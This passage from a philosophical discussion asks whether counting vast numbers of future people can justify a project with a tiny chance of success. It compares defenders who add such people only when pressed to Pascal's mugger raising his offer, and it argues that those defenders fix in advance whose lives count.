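Defenders can justify a weaker project by counting future people. If there will be 10²⁴ of them, each worth as much as a person alive today, the project would be worthwhile even at a probability of 1 in 10²². Caring about future people is reasonable and doesn't by itself make an argument Pascalian. If q is low and d is one in a million, counting them only strengthens a case that is already good. But if the case depends on counting them because its probability is 1 in 10²⁰, it is reckless in Beckstead and Thomas's sense.

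It matters when defenders bring future people into the argument. Those who begin with the 8 billion people alive today, and add future people in distant galaxies only when a critic lowers d, are behaving very much like the mugger, who raises his offer each time Pascal lowers his probability. Defenders avoid this if they decide at the start whose lives count and apply the same rule to rival projects.
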